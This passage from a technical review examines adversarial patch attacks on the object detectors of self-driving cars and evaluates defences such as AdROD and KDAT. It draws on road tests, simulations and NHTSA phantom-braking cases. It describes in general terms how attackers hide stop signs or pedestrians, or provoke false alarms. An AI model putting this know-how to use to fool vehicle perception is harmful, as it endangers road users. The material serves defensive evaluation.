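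The second test targeted AdROD's rule of keeping a low-scoring box if its detectors disagree strongly about it. Wu and colleagues also rewarded the patch for making the detectors agree. All six reward strengths they tried lowered the patch's success rate against AdROD, and strong rewards also made it worse at hiding the sign from the original detector. The two aims seem to conflict, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the same kind of robustness to Jedi.

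Both tests concern AdROD's continuous mode. The tracking mode can't react to a sign that is hidden from the start, so Wu and colleagues suggest running the generated detectors at regular intervals as a fallback.

### Extra effort is a poor measure of robustness

Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues used a different measure of resistance to test KDAT, which retrains a detector to match its own results on clean images. They made a new 75 by 75 pixel patch for each of 100 COCO images and counted the optimisation steps needed to mislead the detector. With KDAT, the average rose from 324.83 to 350.52 steps for Faster R-CNN and from 383.5 to 425.5 for DETR.

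These averages cover only successful attacks, so they would miss any that KDAT blocked altogether. In that case, the share of images on which the attack eventually failed would be more informative. Athalye and colleagues also reject extra effort as a measure of robustness. They consider two defences equally robust if attacks succeed equally often against both, even if an attack takes ten seconds against one and one second against the other. By that standard, 26 more steps on Faster R-CNN add almost no robustness. KDAT's gains against existing patches are real, but an operator should assume that an informed attacker can get past it.

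Retraining on the new patches doesn't solve the problem either, as Bayer and colleagues showed by alternating rounds of attack and training with YOLOv10. They call a patch first-order if they optimised it against the original detector, second-order if they optimised it against a detector hardened on first-order patches, and so on. They tested each detector on four patches per order that had not been used in training. Half of the people in the test images carried a patch, and some images had an extra patch in a random place.

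Hardening recovered only part of the accuracy the detector lost to patches. Bayer and colleagues also tried the patches on 21 unhardened detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. When each round of training used only the newest patches, second-order patches harmed these detectors considerably more than first-order ones. When training kept all the earlier patches, later orders tended to do more harm, though unevenly. Hardening one detector can therefore help an attacker find patches that work better on others. The study covers only person detection and a few rounds, and it doesn't establish whether the cycle of attack and hardening eventually stabilises.

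The last step in testing therefore has to be an attack on the final version. Athalye and colleagues compare this to keeping a test set separate from the training data. Retraining the detector makes the previous adaptive result out of date. Bayer and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours to optimise one patch on a single graphics card, so four new patches take about 14 hours, a modest addition to the time needed to retrain a detector.

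### Attackers who want a false alarm

An attacker can also try to set the defence off. The aim depends on what the defence does when it finds an attack:

| Response to a suspected attack | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|
| Raises an alert | Needless braking, or a driver who stops trusting the alerts |
| Abstains and returns no boxes | A frame in which the car has no detections |
| Rejects the detection | A real stop sign treated as a phantom |
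| Erases the region | A real pedestrian removed with the patch |
| Starts extra detectors | Slower perception |

An attacker can exploit these defences without fooling the detector. If an erasing defence removes a pedestrian along with a poster behind them, the result is the same as a successful hiding attack. With AdROD's tracking mode, an attacker could deliberately trigger the needless activations.

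An operator who lowers the decision threshold after a missed attack makes it easier for an attacker to provoke false alarms. Suppose that a defence gives a clean street a score of 0.2, and that a patch of the permitted size can raise it to 0.5. Suppose also that a hiding patch would normally score 0.8, but an attacker who knows the defence can bring it down to 0.45 without losing the patch's effect. The threshold must be at least 0.5 to prevent provoked alarms and below 0.45 to catch the hiding patch, so no setting stops both attacks.

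DetectorGuard has the same conflict. Its proof doesn't limit the evidence that a patch can add, and a 32-pixel patch influences a large enough block of the map to hold the whole cluster needed for an alert, so the clustering step probably wouldn't stop a patch made to look like an object. Lowering the threshold T raises certified recall but also reduces the evidence that such a patch has to add.

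The false alarm rate measured on clean recordings is no guarantee under attack, because a scene that someone has altered to provoke an alarm is unlike the calibration cases. A defence with one false alarm in 1,000 hours of ordinary driving could raise one every time a car passes a certain poster. The attacker also chooses when to trigger the alarm, for example when a lorry is close behind.

In the adaptive tests of AdROD, KDAT, the defensive patches and the nine APDE defences, the attacker tried to make the system miss or misread something, and nobody counted the alarms or erasures that a patch could provoke. The closest evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who tested appearing attacks without adapting them to the defences. On SSD without a defence, the patches gave an AP of 2.99 for people who were not there. A perfect defence would reduce that to 0, but it rose to 7.01 with SAC, 12.01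 with Zmask and 12.58 with DIFFender.

An operator can measure provoked alarms by following the same five steps with the opposite aim. The tester starts from clean scenes, optimises patches of a stated size to raise the defence's score, and reports the share of scenes in which the defence raises an alarm, rejects a real object or erases one. The tester should report this provoked false alarm rate alongside the ordinary one at every threshold under consideration. For a car, the rate should include cases where the patch is on a poster and not on the object itself.

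## False alarms and missed attacks on the road

A car's software rarely acts on a single frame. It combines detections over time and may keep track of an object after the camera has lost it, so an error in one frame can have no effect or last for the whole approach. Attack success rates and false alarm rates measured per frame, image or object therefore don't directly give the number of missed stops or needless braking events.

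### Approaching a patched stop sign

Wu and colleagues attached a printed SysAdv patch to a stop sign on a private road and drove towards it from 20 metres away. These are the attack success rates against the undefended YOLO detector, again as the share of frames in which it missed, mislabelled or badly misplaced the sign:

| Distance to the sign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 20–12 m | No effect |
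| 12–8 m | 78% |
| 8–4 m | 100% |
| 4–1 m | 46% |

From far away, the camera could not resolve the patch's pattern. Very close up, the patch worked less well because it had been optimised on few such views. With AdROD, which generates new detectors for every frame, the attack's average success rate fell to 2.5% in the continuous mode and 5.8% in the tracking mode. The tracking mode does a little worse because it starts its extra detectors only after the original detector has lost the sign. In one recorded approach, the original detector lost the sign in frame 126 and the extra detectors started in frame 128.

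Even without a defence, a car may stop at this sign. At 20 km/h, it takes about 1.4 seconds to go from 20 metres to 12 metres from the sign, while the detector still finds it. If the car starts braking then, the patch takes effect too late. At 40 km/h, the car has half as long to detect the sign and needs four times the braking distance, about 15 metres at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, so it would have to start braking before the patch begins to work.

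AdROD did less well in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party. There, a camera recorded 10 images a second from a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, and its wide field of view made the sign smaller in the image. Wu and colleagues optimised one patch for images 640 pixels wide and another for 1,280, and ran the detectors on the recordings afterwards:

| Patch | No defence | AdROD, continuous | AdROD, tracking |
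|---|---|---|---|
| 640 pixels | 71.9% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| 1,280 pixels | 75.9% | 31.0% | 34.5% |

The remaining success rates of 22% to 35% are several times higher than on the private road. The smaller sign is a likely reason, but the sample is also small. The rates in the first row are all multiples of 1/32 and those in the second are multiples of 1/29, so each patch was probably in view for only about 30 frames, or three seconds. One more missed frame would raise a rate by about three points.

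### Simulated stops

To find out whether the remaining misses matter, Wu and colleagues simulated a car in OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator. The car approached a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and updated its perception and control 20 times a second. It began braking once the detector had found the sign in at least three frames within a short time, including two in a row. Under this rule, a single false detection can't stop the car, and a hiding patch has to suppress nearly every detection until it is too late to brake.

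Without a patch, the car stopped before the line at every speed, with or without AdROD. With a patch, the undefended car's stopping performance fell rapidly as its speed rose. AdROD's continuous mode missed no stops at any speed. The tracking mode missed none up to 35 km/h and only rarely missed one at 40 km/h, where the sign was in view for so few frames that the tracker sometimes hadn't established a track.

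The result also held when the patch was less conspicuous. Wu and colleagues adjusted the patch's brightness towards the scene's, which weakened the attack. At 40 km/h, the undefended car still missed more than half of its stops with a 60% adjustment and more than 10% with a full adjustment. The car with AdROD missed none.

Up to 35 km/h, the tracking mode stopped the car slightly farther before the line than the continuous mode, because it followed the sign continuously once it had started. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode left more room, because the tracking mode starts only after three missed frames. That wait takes about 0.15 seconds, in which the car travels 1.7 metres.

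Wu and colleagues also slowed perception to as few as five updates a second, as might happen on a busy computer. At 20 to 30 km/h, this made almost no difference. At 40 km/h, the continuous mode still missed no stops, but the tracking mode missed more at 5 to 10 updates a second. This test is realistic for the continuous mode, which ran at 5.4 frames a second on a small vehicle computer. The tracking mode would be less likely to run as slowly as in the test, because it ran at 13.9 frames a second on the same computer during an attack.

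Every simulated run had a real stop sign, so the runs can't show how often the car would stop needlessly. AdROD adds some wrong boxes on clean images, and the three-frame rule would remove those that flicker. But if several generated detectors mistook a red shop sign for a stop sign in frame after frame, the car would still stop.

### Printed patches on people

The stop sign tests used one patch design and one defence. Zheng and colleagues tested the defences in their APDE benchmark on 30 patches meant to hide people. They took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, angles up to 90 degrees to either side and five levels of light.

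The attacks weakened with distance, and AP for people rose from about 60 at close range to 85 at 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, where AP was 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. The effects of distance, light and angle are hard to separate fully because there are only 18 frames per patch, and covering every combination of distance and light at just two angles would take 30.

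Defences that worked well on digital patches generally worked on printed ones too, and LGS and NAPGuard removed the printed patches effectively. PAD was the exception and fell behind many other defences. It found and removed the patches, but it also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them.

The tested distances suit a doorway camera better than a car. A car at 40 km/h covers 9 metres, the longest distance tested, in 0.8 seconds, so a driver would already need to be braking at that point.

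### Commercial sign recognition

Attacks on production cars add another difficulty, because the attacker doesn't have access to the detector. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars. To protect the manufacturers, they don't say which four of these five models they used: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both.

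The researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which had all worked in earlier physical tests on detectors they were not optimised on. They optimised each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, attached the results to signs beside a rooftop car park and drove past at 5 miles an hour on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They tested every attack and model with five pairings of car and sign type, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

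Two combinations worked every time and 28 never did, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar detectors. Three failures are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. The failure of 28 combinations is much stronger evidence that the attacks don't transfer reliably. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, the one that recognises both types of sign. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the car's manufacturer.

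They then found a design feature, which they call spatial memorisation, that makes hiding attacks harder. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. In every run, three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. An ordinary object tracker forgets an object within about three seconds.

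In a car with this memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose a hiding patch and an appearing patch both fail in the first half of the approach and always work in the second, so each has an average success rate of 50%. The hiding patch fails overall because the car has already stored the real sign by the second half, and the appearing patch succeeds because the car then stores the fake one. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks for a car with this memory, some rates of roughly 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the detector.

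SysAdv's results on the private road fit this pattern. The patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, so a car with memory would probably have stored the sign before the patch could hide it. At 40 km/h, the car covers that stretch in 0.7 seconds, less than the shortest display Wang and colleagues tried, so memory might help less at higher speeds.

Memory doesn't explain all of the failed attacks. The one car without memory resisted all six stop sign attacks, and the only car they fooled had it. Wang and colleagues describe memory as one major factor that might be responsible. The patches probably also failed to transfer to most of the commercial detectors.

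Phantoms and other fake signs are more dangerous to a car that remembers the signs it detects. Suppose a module like GhostBusters checks a phantom in 60 frames and wrongly accepts it in 0.6% of checks. If the errors were independent, the module would accept the phantom at least once in about 30% of approaches, and the car would then remember it. The car would miss a real sign only if the module rejected it in all 60 frames. Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, a car with memory can use a stricter check on signs than a car without it, provided the check happens before the car stores the sign. Memory does not help with pedestrians, because they move.

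### What needless braking costs

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has records of what happens when production cars brake unnecessarily. These events involve ordinary driver-assistance systems rather than patch defences, and none is known to be an attack. But a defence that brakes on a false alarm would cause the same kind of event.

| Vehicles | Number | Reports | Alleged crashes | Status |
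|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 1,182 owner complaints | 0 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–2022, and Accord, 2018–2022 | About 3 million | 1,294 owner complaints | 47 | Engineering analysis opened in April 2024 |
| Honda Insight, 2019–2022, and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,125 | 106 owner complaints | 3 | Engineering analysis opened in January 2025 |
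| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, 2025–2026 | 421,078 | 376 reports to Hyundai | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |

The Tesla case concerned sudden slowing with cruise control or Autopilot engaged, often called phantom braking. NHTSA had 354 complaints when it opened the case in February 2022, according to a summary from its defects office, *ODI Resume* (2022). The closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), lists about 25,900 reports, including Tesla's own, after removing duplicates. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles an hour at motorway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator.

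Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and NHTSA received only three reports in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but said this was not a finding that no defect exists. Complaints also rose with news coverage and recalls, so their number can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

Honda's cases involve automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder. NHTSA counts 93 injury incidents for the CR-V and Accord, as well as the 47 crashes. Honda argued that some customers may not have understood the system's limits, but many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal. Carrier Management (2024) gives 2,876 complaints for the same case, probably because it also counts reports from Honda. It explains that NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can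 demand a recall.

The Honda Insight and Passport case also began with reports of sudden braking with no apparent obstacle. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records 475 of them after removing duplicates. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002*, a page on the complaints site CarComplaints.com, lists the case as pending, with no recall.

Hyundai's recall comes closest to a case of a badly set decision threshold. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai attributes the early braking to front-camera software "conservatively tuned" to detect an impending crash. The software braked earlier than drivers expected, and in four cases a vehicle behind hit the Hyundai, allegedly injuring four people. The remedy is retuned software. Hyundai opened its investigation in January 2025, first reproduced the fault that June and decided on the recall in May 2026, so a rare false alarm can take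 more than a year to find and correct.

These numbers set a demanding standard. A defence that braked falsely once in 167 hours, the rate in the earlier calibration example, would do so about twice a year in a car driven an hour a day. Across the recalled Hyundais, that would be roughly 900,000 false braking events a year, whereas Hyundai received 376 reports in 18 months. Most drivers probably don't report needless braking, but the gap is very large.

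### Lost detections without an attacker

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) studied how flashing emergency lights affect object detectors, after 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Using the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, the researchers filmed a car for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on. The confidence of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4. In one pair of frames, SSD's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The effect appeared mainly in the dark, and adding an object tracker did not remove it.

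The experiment doesn't explain the crashes, because Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's own detector and driver distraction was a primary cause. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had "not responded appropriately" to emergency lights. An attacker could also use such lights on purpose.

When a detector intermittently loses a car, its output looks much like the output for a car with a hiding patch. The car's low-scoring box would trigger the canary and woodpecker checks of Feng and colleagues, and AdROD's tracking mode would start its extra detectors if the car stayed missing for three frames. These are false alarms under the usual definition because there is no attack, but slowing down is still the right response because the detector has lost a real vehicle in the road.

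Testers should count alarms raised when the detector has lost a real object separately from alarms raised when it has missed nothing. Otherwise, an operator who raises the decision threshold to reduce "false" alarms at night could lose useful warnings about parked ambulances. The clean recordings used for calibration should include emergency vehicles with their lights on, so that testers can check which kind of alarm they cause.

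Reducing the flicker itself would also help. The flare-removal methods Feldman and colleagues tried produced better images but did little to improve detection. Their own method, Caracetamol, combines a network that removes flare with a second detector trained on images of emergency vehicles, and keeps everything the original detector finds. For YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, it raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 while processing 30 to 50 frames a second.

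### Responding to an alarm

This table compares four possible responses to an alarm:

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the object | The car disregards a real sign or person | The car avoids reacting to a fake |
| Slow down | A short delay and some risk from behind | More time and more frames to find the object |
| Hand over to the driver | An interruption, and less trust in later alarms | An attentive driver can react |
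| Ask another sensor | Little harm if the sensor answers quickly | Confirmation of solid objects, but not of what a sign says |

Ignoring an object after an alarm makes sense only when the alarm means the object may be fake, and it is rarely acceptable for a pedestrian. Ignoring a sign is safer if the car remembers the signs it has accepted, because a real sign then needs to pass the check only once.

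Slowing down gently looks much less dangerous than emergency braking. In the Tesla case, NHTSA found that the slowing did not bring the vehicle behind close enough to cause a collision, while emergency braking in the Hondas and Hyundais allegedly led to crashes. The systems and their drivers differ, and Tesla's drivers could press the accelerator, so a driverless car might not do as well. Slowing has a clearer benefit during an attack. Going from 40 to 30 km/h shortens the braking distance from about 15 metres to 9, at the same deceleration as before. It also brings the car into the speed range where neither AdROD mode missed a stop in the simulation.

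Handing control to the driver requires an attentive driver and enough time. At 40 km/h, a patch that starts to work at 12 metres leaves just over a second, too little for someone who has to look up, find the hazard and brake. A driver who has heard hundreds of false alarms will probably be slower still. Handovers suit early warnings, such as a doubtful sign far ahead, and are not possible in a driverless car.

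A second sensor can confirm or rule out some alarms within a fraction of a second. NHTSA found that some of the reports of needless braking in Teslas were consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which suggests that radar had been preventing some of it. But a second sensor helps only if the software gives it enough weight. The Tesla that Nassi and colleagues tested slowed for a projected image of a pedestrian, although its radar could not have detected a solid object there.

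If a patch may be hiding a pedestrian, the car could start slowing gently at once, check LiDAR or radar, and brake hard only if one of them detects a solid object. If a stop sign may be hidden or fake, LiDAR might detect a metal plate but could not read it. A map of known signs would be more useful, but it would be wrong at new roadworks, where the car would have to keep slowing until the camera or the driver established whether there was a real stop sign.
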